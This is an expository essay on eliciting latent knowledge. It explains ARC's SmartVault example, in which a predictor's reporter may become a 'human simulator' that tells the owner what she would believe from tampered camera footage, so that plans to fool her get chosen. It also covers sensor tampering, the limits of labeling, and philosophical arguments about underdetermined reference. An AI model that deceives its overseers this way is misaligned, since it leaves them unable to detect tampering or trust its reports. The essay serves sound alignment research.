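# Underdetermination of machine-to-human translators by labeled training data

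## The predictor, the reporter and two ways of answering

A machine-learning model that forecasts events well can contain information about the world that never appears in its forecasts. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of extracting that information in a form people can understand. An obvious method is to train a second component to read the model's internal state and answer questions in ordinary language, using cases where people already know the right answers. But many ways of turning internal states into answers agree on all of those cases and disagree elsewhere, so the cases alone do not determine which one training will produce. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that several hypotheses fit all the available evidence and assumptions but still disagree about something else.

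*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the standard statement of the problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published it as its first technical report and described the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world to a human's. Most of the argument relies on one invented example.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that guards a diamond. It has so many sensors and actuators, combining in such complicated ways, that the owner cannot run it by hand and leaves the job to an AI system. The core of that system is the predictor, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, a second model learns to match their ratings, and a search procedure looks for the sequence of actions whose predicted footage the second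 model rates highest.

Every rating in this arrangement is based on footage. A plan that stops a robber therefore rates well, but so does one that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while the robber leaves with the stone. An owner who cannot follow a long list of actuator commands cannot tell which kind of plan she is getting. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all, and partly because an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system is already in a bad position. Sending in a guard to look only adds one more sensor. In the worst case, the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself.

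The owner could also look for the missing fact in the predictor. Once the picture is in front of the lens, the footage depends on the picture instead of the room, so a predictor that gets such footage right for the right reasons has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. If the owner could ask it whether the camera shows what is really happening, a "no" would be enough for her to reject the plan, even if she didn't understand how the trick worked.

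### A reporter trained on easy cases

The predictor's latent state consists of its internal variables on a given input. The reporter takes the latent state and a question and returns an answer in human language. Christiano and colleagues picture it as a second output attached to the same network, sharing all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening.

They also write out a version in code. Its predictor is a variational autoencoder, a model that represents each observation with a list of numbers, $z$, which serves as the latent state. One part of the model gives a probability distribution over $z$ from the earlier footage and the plan. A second gives the distribution over $z$ when the later footage is also known, and a third turns $z$ back into footage. To train the reporter, the program draws an example consisting of earlier footage, a plan and later footage. A person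 asks a question about the example that she thinks has an unambiguous answer. The program samples $z$ from the distribution that uses the later footage, the reporter answers from the question and $z$ alone, and the person assigns a penalty, which is zero for a good answer. The reporter never receives the footage itself, but it can reconstruct the footage because $z$ holds the information the model uses to generate it.

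The questions have to come from labeled cases, which are situations that people can judge with confidence. For the SmartVault, a weak AI could operate the actuators, so that people can follow everything that happens from the footage and the commands. It may sometimes tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice. The hope is that a reporter trained on these cases will still answer correctly when a stronger system runs the vault and people can no longer check. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already understands the situation and the most natural way to answer may be to put that understanding into words.

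### Two reporters that pass the same training

To see how the hope could fail, they suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, and each variable has a table of probabilities for its values given the values of the variables that point to it. Inference means fixing the observed variables and computing the probabilities of the others. The SmartVault predictor fixes the earlier footage and the plan, then infers the rest, including a probability distribution over the later footage.

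The people who write the labels have their own Bayes net. The predictor's net might have a variable for every position in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. The human net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The two nets have different ontologies, meaning the sets of variables and concepts they use to represent the world.

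The simplification is fair, although nobody at ARC thought that a real network works this neatly. ARC wanted a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so a method that fails when the predictor is a Bayes net does not meet that goal.

In this setting, the intended reporter is the direct translator. It takes the probabilities the predictor has already inferred and, for each human variable, applies a function that computes its value from the predictor's variables. For the diamond's location, the function searches the positions in space for the diamond and checks which of the human options its position falls under. The direct translator then answers the question using the human variables a person would have consulted.

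The human simulator takes only the earlier footage, the plan and the predicted later footage from the latent state of the predictor's net. It feeds them into a copy of the human net, makes the inferences a person would make after seeing them, and answers from the result.

To see how the two can differ, suppose a human cannot follow a plan, and the human net assigns 99% probability to the diamond staying put, 0.99% to a theft in plain view, and 0.01% to a theft hidden by a fake picture good enough to fool her. The question is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

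In the easy case, a robber takes the diamond and walks out past the camera. The predictor's variables represent the pedestal as empty and the diamond as in the robber's pack, so the direct translator answers no. The predicted footage shows an empty pedestal. In the human net, only a theft in plain view would produce that footage, so the human simulator also answers no. A person labeling the case would give the same answer.

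In the hidden theft, the picture is in front of the lens. The predictor's variables again represent air on the pedestal and the diamond in a pack, so the direct translator again answers no. But the predicted footage shows a diamond. Only two of the three human hypotheses fit that footage, and the probability that the diamond is safe is 99 / (99 + 0.01), or about 99.99%, so the human simulator answers yes. If the owner uses the human simulator's answers to choose among plans, the search again favors plans that fool her.

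In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, an earlier post, Christiano wrote the two procedures as formulas. Let $S$ be the set of histories the world could have in the human's model, $P$ the human's probabilities for them, and $O(s)$ the footage that history $s$ would produce. Let $S'$, $P'$ and $O'$ be the same things in the AI's model. $\text{Answer}(q, p)$ is the answer to question $q$ for someone whose beliefs about the histories in $S$ are $p$, and $c$ is the intended map from $S'$ to $S$. For footage $\omega$,

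$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s)=\omega)\big)$$

$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; c(P'(s' \mid O'(s')=\omega))\big)$$

The upper formula is the human simulator and the lower one is the direct translator. The human simulator also maps between the two models, but indirectly. It takes an AI history $s'$, generates the footage $O'(s')$, and returns the human's beliefs given that footage, $P(s \mid O(s)=O'(s'))$. Two AI histories that produce the same footage therefore get the same answer. Christiano's example compares a real cat in a room with a hacked camera that shows a cat. The intended map sends the real cat to "real" and the hacked camera to "fake", while the indirect map sends both to "real".

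All of this assumes that $c$ exists. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no precise account of what the translating functions should do, or even of why we should expect to find them. Their intuition is that each net predicts well because its variables correspond to something real, so one could in principle go from the predictor's variables to the world, and then to the human's variables. ARC repeated the assumption in *Prizes for ELK proposals* and added that it did not know how to do direct translation. $c$ also loses information. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the human's does not, $c$ drops the bacteria, and their effects look like noise in the human's model.

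The right translation is clear in at least some small worlds. Christiano and colleagues give an example in the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor's latent state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. Humans in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the changing counts by objects, one of which has size five and moves diagonally. Two short programs can answer how likely it is that such an object is at a certain place and time, but they compute different things. The direct translator adds up the probabilities of all histories that have the corresponding pattern of five cells there. The human simulator converts each history into counts, infers from the counts what objects a human would believe in, and averages over the histories.

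### When a wrong answer counts as a failure

Christiano and colleagues count a reporter's odd answer against the training method only if the failure is unambiguous, which requires three things. First, the model must understand the question, and it is enough that it can predict what people would say to almost any hypothetical question about the terms. Second, the answer must be plainly wrong, about something concrete that people understand. Third, the model must know that the answer is wrong, which is most likely when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event that the answer denies. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and the reporter says the diamond is still there, the failure is clear, but it would not be clear if someone had replaced the diamond's atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years.

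The argument here depends mostly on the word "know", which they don't formally define. Instead, they list features that together make a strong case that a model had the information for a better answer than the one it gave. The question has to be about a definite thing in the world, with observable effects that people roughly understand, and the two answers have to be far apart. The model must also fully grasp how people use the relevant words. The hidden theft easily meets all of these conditions.

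The remaining conditions concern the predictor's computation. The fact must matter for the predictor's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Some feature of the computation must be robustly correlated with the fact, and that correlation must be part of what causes the low loss. Finally, on the input in question, the same feature must give the prediction a lower loss than it would have had if the reporter's answer had been correct.

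This last requirement excludes predictors that are right by luck. A predictor that missed both the theft and the picture would still forecast a diamond on screen and be more or less right, but we could hardly say it knew the diamond was gone. Suppose instead that the picture reflects the lamps slightly differently from a real diamond, in a way that people ignore, and the predictor gets those reflections right. That forecast would have been worse if the diamond had still been on the pedestal. The predictor's accuracy now depends on representing the picture, so a reporter that answers "the diamond is there" contradicts information that the predictor used.

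Christiano and colleagues do not present the list as a set of necessary conditions, and they say that they do not know how to test an arbitrary model for these features. The list is therefore a standard for judging thought experiments, with people making the final decision, and nobody could simply run it as a test on a trained network. It also leaves some borderline cases. For example, if an AI explained the flu by viruses while its overseers explained it by miasma, they would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure, because the human concept is not rich enough to make statements about it clearly true or false. This ambiguity hardly matters for the SmartVault, because the human simulator gives the wrong answer about the hidden theft no matter how clear the question is or how much the predictor has worked out.

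Christiano earlier called the two ways of answering the "intended policy" and the "instrumental policy." An instrumental policy is any policy that answers well only because good answers bring a low training loss, and the human simulator is the clearest example. On the labeled cases, the simulator does at least as well as the direct translator. It does better where a labeler makes a mistake, because it reproduces the mistake while the direct translator is penalized for being right. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because the problem remains without them. If every label is correct, the two reporters have the same loss and many other translators also fit, so something besides the labels would have to favor the direct translator.

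## Why many translators fit the same labels

The direct translator and the human simulator fit the labels equally well because people label only cases on which the two agree. Some notation makes this precise and shows how many other translators fit equally well.

Let $X$ be the set of all pairs of a latent state and a question. A translator is any function from $X$ to answers that a reporter could compute, and $F$ is the set of all translators. The labeled set $D$ consists of pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, where $y_i$ is the answer a person gave for case $x_i$. The translators that fit the labels are

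$$F_D = \{\, f \in F : f(x_i) = y_i \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,n \,\}.$$

The labels underdetermine the answer to a case $x$ if two translators in $F_D$ answer it differently. If the direct translator is in $F$ and every label is correct, it is also in $F_D$, and further correct labels can remove only its rivals. The owner of the vault doesn't have to remove every rival, because the answer to a case is settled once all the remaining translators agree on it, even if they disagree on other cases. This is an example of what statisticians call partial identification.

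### A vault with four states

Suppose that only two facts about the SmartVault matter. Let $d$ mean that the diamond is on the pedestal, and let $t$ mean that someone has tampered with the camera so that it shows a diamond no matter what. The camera then shows a diamond if $d$ or $t$ holds. The predictor's latent state contains both facts, and the only question is whether the diamond is there. People can answer with confidence only when $t$ is false, so they label two of the four states. Four translators fit:

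| Translator | Diamond there, no tampering (labeled) | Diamond gone, no tampering (labeled) | Diamond there, tampering | Diamond gone, tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | yes | no | yes | no |
| $d$ or $t$ | yes | no | yes | yes |
| $d$ and not $t$ | yes | no | no | no |
| exactly one of $d$ and $t$ | yes | no | no | yes |

The function $d$ is the direct translator. The function "$d$ or $t$" is the human simulator, since it answers yes whenever the camera shows a diamond. With "$d$ and not $t$", an owner would reject some plans that keep the diamond safe, but she would never lose the diamond to a fake picture, so she might not mind the mistake much. The translator in the last row is wrong whenever there is tampering, so nobody would build it deliberately, but it fits the labels as well as the others do.

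A fitting translator must give the two labeled answers but can give either answer in each of the other two states, so there are $2 \times 2 = 4$ fitting translators. With $u$ unlabeled states and yes-or-no answers, there are $2^u$, provided that $F$ contains every function. Even 24 unlabeled states, which is very few for a building full of sensors, leave $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million. In each unlabeled state, half of these translators answer yes and half answer no. Without further assumptions about $F$, or about which of its members training tends to produce, the labels therefore give no reason to expect one answer over the other. Labeling one more state halves the number of fitting translators, but those left are still evenly split on each of the remaining 23 states.

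The count exaggerates the practical difficulty, because real training favors some functions over others. Christiano and colleagues set aside translators that answer correctly except in 2022, when they say "banana", because they expect ordinary regularization (penalties that favor some solutions over others that fit equally well) to rule them out. But a restriction can remove translators like these and still leave the two that matter. For example, if a translator in the four-state vault can combine $d$ and $t$ with "and" and "or" but cannot compute "not", only $d$ and "$d$ or $t$" fit the labels.

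Machine-learning researchers call a related problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong performance on held-out data from the training domain. It shows, with examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics, that such predictors can behave very differently in deployment. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) bases its definition on the number of ways to fit the data that produce different predictions on a new distribution, which is close to the count above. A hospital with two equally good models can collect labeled cases from its own patients and see which model works there. The vault's owner can't do the same because nobody knows how to label the tampered cases.

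*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, 2026) proves a general result of this kind using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's decisions and rewards depend on its environment. It shows that no training strategy relying only on feedback about an agent's behavior can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. This does not imply that training will usually fail, and the paper also shows that correct feedback gives an agent an incentive to answer honestly in some circumstances.

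### Other things that go wrong with labels

Underdetermination is a different problem from a shortage of data, though the two are easy to confuse. If a reporter trained on ten films fails on robberies because none of the films contained one, the owner could fix that by filming some robberies. In the four-state vault, however, both of the states that people can judge already have labels, so a million more examples of those states would not rule out any of the four translators.

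Wrong labels are a different problem because they favor the human simulator over the direct translator, when the two would otherwise fit the data equally well. Suppose a diamond has been stolen but still appears on film, and a labeler answers "yes" when asked whether it is there. If training requires a perfect fit, that single label rules out the direct translator, which would correctly answer "no". Systematic mistakes do more harm than random ones because a model of the labeler can copy them, while no translator can predict random errors from the case.

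Some writers regard such mistakes as the main obstacle. Christiano and colleagues mention Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, who expects that for a sufficiently powerful system the best explanation of the labels will always include a model of the person who assigned them. They are more optimistic and suggest several remedies. The training loss could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, so that copying people's arbitrary choices would not lower the reporter's loss. A second AI could point out ways a judgment might be wrong, and people could then drop the cases they no longer feel sure about. People could also find the few labels that most affect how the reporter handles confusing situations, then recheck or discard them.

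The more labels the reporter needs, the more accurate they must be. If it needs a billion, the error rate should be around one in a billion, but if 10,000 are enough, any rate well below one in 10,000 will do. One way to reduce the number of labels needed is to let the reporter share parameters with the predictor, but if the predictor already models people, this would make the human simulator easier to learn.

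Christiano and colleagues argue that if something besides the labels made a training method favor the direct translator when the labels were perfect, the method would still favor it when a few labels were wrong. They therefore want to find such a method first and then ask how many errors it can tolerate.

Translators can also disagree because a question is vague. If two translators differ on a borderline case, both might be faithful, whereas in a case of underdetermination one answer is right and the labels don't determine which. Even a vague question can have clearly wrong answers. Christiano and colleagues point out that if someone replaced a chair one small piece at a time over a minute, it would still be plainly wrong to answer that the chair had simply been standing there the whole time.

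### Labels from the person who ran the vault

The obvious remedy is to get correct labels for some tampered cases from someone who knows what happened despite the footage. Christiano and colleagues try three ways of doing this. To compare them, suppose there are three ways to fool the camera: a software flaw that a person could find, an attack that people could discover only with the help of AI, and an attack that depends on facts only the predictor represents. The camera is either untampered or fooled in one of these ways, and the diamond is either there or gone, which makes eight states. Labels for the two untampered states leave six unlabeled, so 64 translators fit the labels.

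The first proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the case herself. For example, the camera's software might have a hundred flaws that a person could think of by looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds her plan around flaw 9. An observer who sees the footage and the commands happens to think of flaws 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator's correct label therefore matches the direct translator's answer but not the answer of a reporter that simulates the observer.

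These labels rule out the original human simulator, but a better simulator fits them. It uses the same human Bayes net but does the best inference it can, checking for all hundred flaws instead of the three the observer thought of. It reaches the operator's answer whenever the predictor has detected her trick. When the predictor hasn't detected it, the direct translator also gets the case wrong, so no label favors the direct translator over this simulator. In the eight-state vault, the operator has labeled two more states, and 16 translators still fit all the labels.

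The improved simulator fails when a stronger AI runs the vault and finds an attack outside the human net. In Christiano and colleagues' example, the AI exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to a person. Training the reporter to predict the operator's label would probably not fix this. The operator always knows what she did, but a human who carried out the transistor attack would most likely have stumbled on it by accident, and she would be as surprised by the result as anyone watching.

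*Split Personality Training* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It trains an honest persona to reveal what a model knows. The training data must contain information that an outside reviewer would lack, since otherwise the easiest thing for the model to learn is to simulate the reviewer. An external model is therefore shown both a biased and an unbiased set of instructions, along with which response came from each. The labels then rule out a model that simulates someone who sees only the responses. By the argument about the operator, they do not rule out a model that simulates a reviewer who has seen both sets of instructions, and that goes wrong on matters even this reviewer would not know about.

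Extra sensors can also give the labeler information that is not in the footage. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers showing the labeler readings from sensors that the predictor was never asked to predict. A human simulator can still fit these labels by predicting the readings of all the sensors and inferring what a person would conclude from them. It may be able to guess where the hidden sensors are with little computation, for example from the owner's past behavior, and its guesses do not have to be perfect.

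Experiments after the event have a different problem, because an AI that has tampered with the camera may have tampered with the instruments too. If another AI designs the experiments, it could also tamper with the sensors and produce evidence of a problem that doesn't exist. The owner might try to tell real evidence from fabricated evidence by counting the steps needed to produce it, on the theory that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. But suppose that tampering for $10N+100$ steps takes $N$ steps to expose. An attempt of 200 steps then takes 10 to expose, while one of 3,100 steps takes 300, which is longer than the whole 200-step attempt, so the most thorough tampering would look the safest.

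### Labels from people with AI assistants

If the trouble is that people don't know enough, AI systems could help them learn more. The second proposal is to automate as much as possible of what Christiano and colleagues call "doing science", which covers everything people ordinarily do to improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments. The assistants might come from debate, iterated amplification or recursive reward modeling, which all try to keep AI systems honest by breaking a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. All of these methods have problems, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that they work and that the assistants honestly report whatever they find.

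An operator with such assistants can carry out and label attacks that nobody could have thought of before. Even perfect inference in the original human net would miss these attacks, so the new labels rule out the simulator that fit the operator's earlier labels. Its replacement does its best inference in the best net that people could come to understand within the computing budget. In the eight-state vault, four translators still fit the labels. They correspond to the four in the table, but now disagree only about the attack that nobody but the predictor has worked out.

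The budget matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little to the compute needed to train the predictor. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its loss, may find some kinds of knowledge much more efficiently than science does. In their example, training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could easily take far less compute than training a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

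One could also try to extrapolate from the labels people can give in practice to the labels they would give with unlimited help. Let $H(n)$ be the $n$th in a series of ever more careful and better-informed overseers, and suppose that their judgments eventually reach the truth. Developers train the reporter on the judgments of $H(1)$ to $H(N)$ and hope that it generalizes to the truth. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews 197 proposals entered in a contest, the reporter might instead learn to simulate $H(M)$ for some $M$ greater than $N$. That overseer is better than any in the training data but can still miss some kinds of tampering.

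Telling the reporter which overseer gave each label keeps it from using one simulation for all the labels. It then has to learn how the judgment changes with $n$, and the owner can ask for a very large $n$. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a design of this kind for language models. The method conditions the model on a range of oversight levels during training, and in deployment it tries to draw on the model's latent knowledge of an ideal evaluator. In the notation above, $n$ becomes part of the case, and every case with $n$ greater than $N$ is unlabeled. The Alignment Research Center expects the simplest model of such data to describe how the labels actually came about, and that model could behave badly when given an $n$ that this process could never have produced. This worst-case objection leaves open how well the method works on current models.

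### Labels from the best available model of the world

The third proposal is for people to adopt the knowledge that gradient descent finds, even if science could not have found it. Imitative generalization, a speculative method that Christiano and colleagues describe only roughly, searches for the change to the human Bayes net that would lead a person to make the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable. To do this, it learns to predict the forecasts a person would make after adopting each change. A person then uses the improved net, with AI assistance, to run the vault and label the results.

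If the improved net still has a variable for the diamond, people can use it to label the attack that science missed, and those labels rule out the simulator based on the best net science could produce. In the eight-state vault, only the direct translator would remain. But the search rewards good forecasts of footage, and the net with the best forecasts may have no variable that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. The variables might also keep their old names but have different meanings, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People could then forecast the footage very well and still not know how to label anything else. Without labels for the cases that distinguish the two translators, the simulator that the method was supposed to eliminate would still fit.

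Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the program that runs our universe, along with a computer fast enough to run it. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules themselves, but once given the program, they might work out within a few years which parts of it correspond to everyday objects. The right correspondence could be obvious once they found it. But nobody has described how people would recognize the right correspondence for an arbitrary model of the world, and finding it is the same problem as finding the direct translator. Imitative generalization therefore can't supply the missing labels unless someone has already solved that problem.

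### How far labels can reach

The argument that better labels don't close the gap has four premises:

1. The direct translator exists, a reporter could compute it, and it agrees with all the labels.
2. For any labeling process that people can afford, the predictor represents some facts that the process would get wrong.
3. A reporter could compute what the labeling process would conclude in every case, including the cases that nobody labeled.
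4. Training chooses among reporters only by how well they fit the labels.

If all four hold, $F_D$ contains both the direct translator and a simulator of the labeling process. The two give different answers about the facts that the process gets wrong, and training provides no basis for choosing between them.

The assumption that a reporter could simulate the whole labeling process is less certain now that the process includes people, their assistants, and the assistants' assistants. The Alignment Research Center concedes that such a simulator might be too slow or too complex to learn, or might answer every question correctly. It does not accept either possibility without a new argument, and anyone making that argument would have to explain where the complexity comes from and why it would make a difference on the training data.

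Most of the disagreement is about whether some facts remain out of reach of every practical labeling process. *Prizes for ELK proposals* expects that people could eventually understand the missing facts, given enough time or enough help from AI. So the premise is that gradient descent can give a predictor knowledge that people could not acquire with a similar amount of computation. The main support for this is the comparison with protein folding and a rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a training method is safe. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the counterexample would fail if someone showed that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can.

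"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) gives examples that unevenly support the premise that an AI may use different concepts from people. The easiest mismatch to picture is between a person who thinks about solid objects and an AI that thinks about atoms. The report describes this as an unusually good candidate for a case where science would be more efficient than gradient descent and the right translation would be fairly easy to pick out. Messy differences that people have no good words for are a much greater concern in the report. As evidence that such differences might exist, it cites large language models, whose internal computations people could only partly recognize in 2021. According to the report, those computations may still turn out to use mostly familiar concepts.

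Many optimists accept that a superintelligent system might know things that no practical process could uncover, but they expect assisted labeling, through debate or recursive reward modeling, to work on weaker systems. Those systems could then help find a better method before anyone needs it. If so, the translators that still fit the labels would disagree only about attacks that no system in use could carry out. Christiano and colleagues answer that a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after the systems reach human level, perhaps too quickly for anyone to replace it.

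The two sides are partly answering different questions. The argument from the four premises shows that labels alone don't guarantee a correct translator, but the optimists could accept this and still be right about the systems people actually build. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained reporters go wrong on cases beyond their labels. The Alignment Research Center likewise presents its own counterexamples as possible failures, without estimating how probable they are.

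For the worst case, *Prizes for ELK proposals* concludes that better data will probably not be enough and that the training loss should also depend on the structure of the reporter, not only on how well its answers fit the labels. It says one likely way this conclusion could be wrong is that someone finds a way to make gaming the loss computationally hard, probably by using the AI to help compute the loss.

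## Reinterpretation arguments in the philosophy of language

Long before anyone proposed training a reporter, philosophers argued that how people use words does not settle what the words refer to. Training a reporter raises a similar problem, because it searches for a way of reading the predictor that agrees with people's answers. But the philosophical arguments differ in what they assume, and some of the reinterpretations they describe would not harm the vault's owner.

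### Gavagai and quus

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist translating the language of a people no outsider has met. She can rely only on what speakers do and what is happening around them. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. She then works out which sounds mean yes and no, asks "Gavagai?" in many situations, and checks whether speakers agree whenever she would agree to "Rabbit?"

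Even if the guess passes every such test, "gavagai" could still apply to brief stages of a rabbit's life, or to attached parts of a rabbit, since these are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to translate the word for "same", and an odd translation of "same" could make up for an odd translation of "gavagai".

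The competing translations differ in what the word applies to, but not in when the whole sentence should be said. If a reporter says that the diamond is on the pedestal exactly when it is there, the vault's owner has no reason to care whether the reporter's word "diamond" applies to diamonds or to stages of diamonds.

Quine's account of why a speaker agrees to "Gavagai?" should worry her more. He insists that a pattern of stimulation, such as light reaching the eye, prompts the agreement, and not the rabbit itself. A counterfeit rabbit could produce the same pattern, and the speaker would then agree just the same. The human simulator has the corresponding fault, because it gives the same answer in any two situations that produce the same footage.

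Quine also makes a much stronger claim, that two translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say, yet translate the same sentence into English sentences that are not even loosely equivalent. The rabbit example doesn't establish this, because the whole sentences match in that case. The problem of training a reporter doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because a reporter only has to fit a finite set of labels, whereas Quine gives his linguist every response that speakers would make to any stimulation.

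Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) also begins with a finite set of cases. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines "quus" as an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum you have done fits both operations. The right answer to "68 plus 57" is 125 if you have always meant addition by "plus", but 5 if you have always meant quus. Kripke's skeptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant addition. Kripke argues that it can't be your disposition to say 125, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a theory that identifies meaning with dispositions would have to count the mistakes as correct.

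Quus fits a speaker's past sums in the way that a rival translator fits the labels. But Kripke's skeptic doubts that any fact settles what the speaker meant, even if we know everything about her, whereas the owner assumes that a right translation exists and wants to know how training could find it. Quus is also a poor model of the human simulator, the rival the owner has most reason to fear. Quus changes its rule at an arbitrary number, much like a reporter that starts saying "banana" in 2022, and ordinary regularization might remove both. The human simulator follows the same procedure in every case, so it has no such arbitrary change for regularization to penalize.

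### Changing every reference without changing a truth value

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument works even if people agree about the truth value of every sentence. Take a world with three objects, a diamond, a robber and a picture, in which the robber is holding the diamond. The language has a name for each object, a predicate "sparkles" that is true only of the diamond, and a relation "is holding" that is true only of the robber and the diamond, in that order. Now replace the diamond with the robber, the robber with the picture, and the picture with the diamond in what every word refers to:

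| Word | Ordinary reference | Reference after the permutation |
|---|---|---|
| "Diamond" | the diamond | the robber |
| "Robber" | the robber | the picture |
| "Picture" | the picture | the diamond |
| "sparkles" | the diamond | the robber |
| "is holding" | the robber, then the diamond | the picture, then the robber |

"Robber is holding Diamond" is true on the ordinary reading. On the new reading, "Robber" refers to the picture, "Diamond" refers to the robber, and "is holding" is true of that pair, so the sentence is still true. "Picture sparkles" is false on the ordinary reading. On the new one, "Picture" refers to the diamond and "sparkles" is true only of the robber, so the sentence is still false. "Something sparkles and Robber is holding it" is true on both readings, because of the diamond on the ordinary reading and because of the robber on the new one.

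The same reasoning covers every sentence of the language. Let $I$ be the ordinary interpretation and $\pi$ the permutation. For a name $a$ and a predicate $P$, the new interpretation is

$$I_\pi(a) = \pi(I(a)), \qquad I_\pi(P) = \{\pi(x) : x \in I(P)\}.$$

Since $\pi$ never sends two objects to the same place, $I(a)$ is in $I(P)$ exactly when $I_\pi(a)$ is in $I_\pi(P)$. The same is true of relations, with pairs in place of single objects. "Not", "and" and "or" depend only on the truth values of their parts, and "every" and "some" still range over the same three objects, so longer sentences keep their truth values too. The logical words keep their meanings, as would a predicate that was true of everything or of nothing. Three objects have six permutations, two of which move every object, and ten objects have 3,628,800.

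Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, gives the example of exchanging cats and dogs and adjusting every other predicate to match. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he shows that a reinterpretation can also preserve truth values in every possible world if it varies with the facts. His example is "A cat is on a mat". If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their ordinary meanings. If no cat is on a mat, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to quarks. The reinterpreted sentence is true in exactly the same situations as the original.

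An older argument shows how little structure alone can determine. Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world behind our perceptions, not what its objects and relations are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that any collection of things has any given structure, as long as it contains the right number of things. Suppose someone claims that some relation puts three objects in a line. We can make this true of any three objects by listing which comes before which and calling the list a relation. Unless we restrict which relations count, we learn only the number of objects from the claim. The same problem affects a method that looks for a part of the predictor with the structure of the human model. If the method can group the predictor's parts in any way, it will find a match once there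 are enough parts. Researchers have since proved a related result for unrestricted maps into neural networks.

Putnam also uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that every consistent first-order theory has a model, which is a collection of objects and relations that makes the theory's sentences true. He applies it to an ideal theory that passes every test people could devise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* gives a version for an infinite world. Since the ideal theory has a model, another theorem guarantees a model with as many members as the world has objects. One can then pair each member with a different object, so that every object is paired, and interpret the theory's words to match, which makes the theory true of the world.

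Putnam's construction works even if the theory agrees with everything people could observe. He assumes this agreement and puts the observable things themselves into the model, but the terms for everything else can still be interpreted in different ways. He rejects the idea that a language whose use is completely settled could still need an interpretation from outside, rather than concluding that "cat" might really refer to dogs. He holds that either use already fixes the interpretation or nothing can.

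### A translator that makes the teacher's answers true

A 2022 forum post by c.trout, *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction*, applies these arguments to eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In the post, a translator is a kind of dictionary that connects human words to parts of the predictor's network. Training searches for a dictionary under which the teacher's answers are true. The intended dictionary connects "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds. Another might connect it to the representation of eggs, and c.trout expects training to select that dictionary if it makes more of the teacher's answers true. If the predictor is big enough, many different dictionaries make the same set of answers true.

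To separate this problem from lying, c.trout supposes that training always produces an honest translator. Such a translator looks up the words of each possible answer in its dictionary, checks whether the answer, read that way, is true of the predictor's state, and never changes the result to match the teacher's opinion. It can still be wrong if its dictionary connects "the diamond is there" to the predictor's representation of what the camera shows. During the hidden theft, the camera shows a diamond, so the translator honestly answers yes, although the owner was asking about the diamond itself.

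If the predictor models people, the translator can use another bad dictionary, which connects the same sentence to the predictor's representation of what the teacher would conclude. c.trout thinks this case is avoidable, partly because not every predictor will contain a model of people. He or she gives more weight to what the post calls a Gödelizer, a translator that works out what the teacher would say and then constructs a dictionary that makes that answer true.

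The Gödelizer sounds contrived, as c.trout concedes, because a translator that can already predict what the teacher would say gains nothing by building a dictionary. The post suggests that a network might learn to construct such dictionaries without simulating the teacher, but leaves the question to future research. Gödel's theorem guarantees that a consistent set of answers has a model, but not that one can be built from the parts of a given predictor, or that gradient descent would find it.

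### Labels on many latent states

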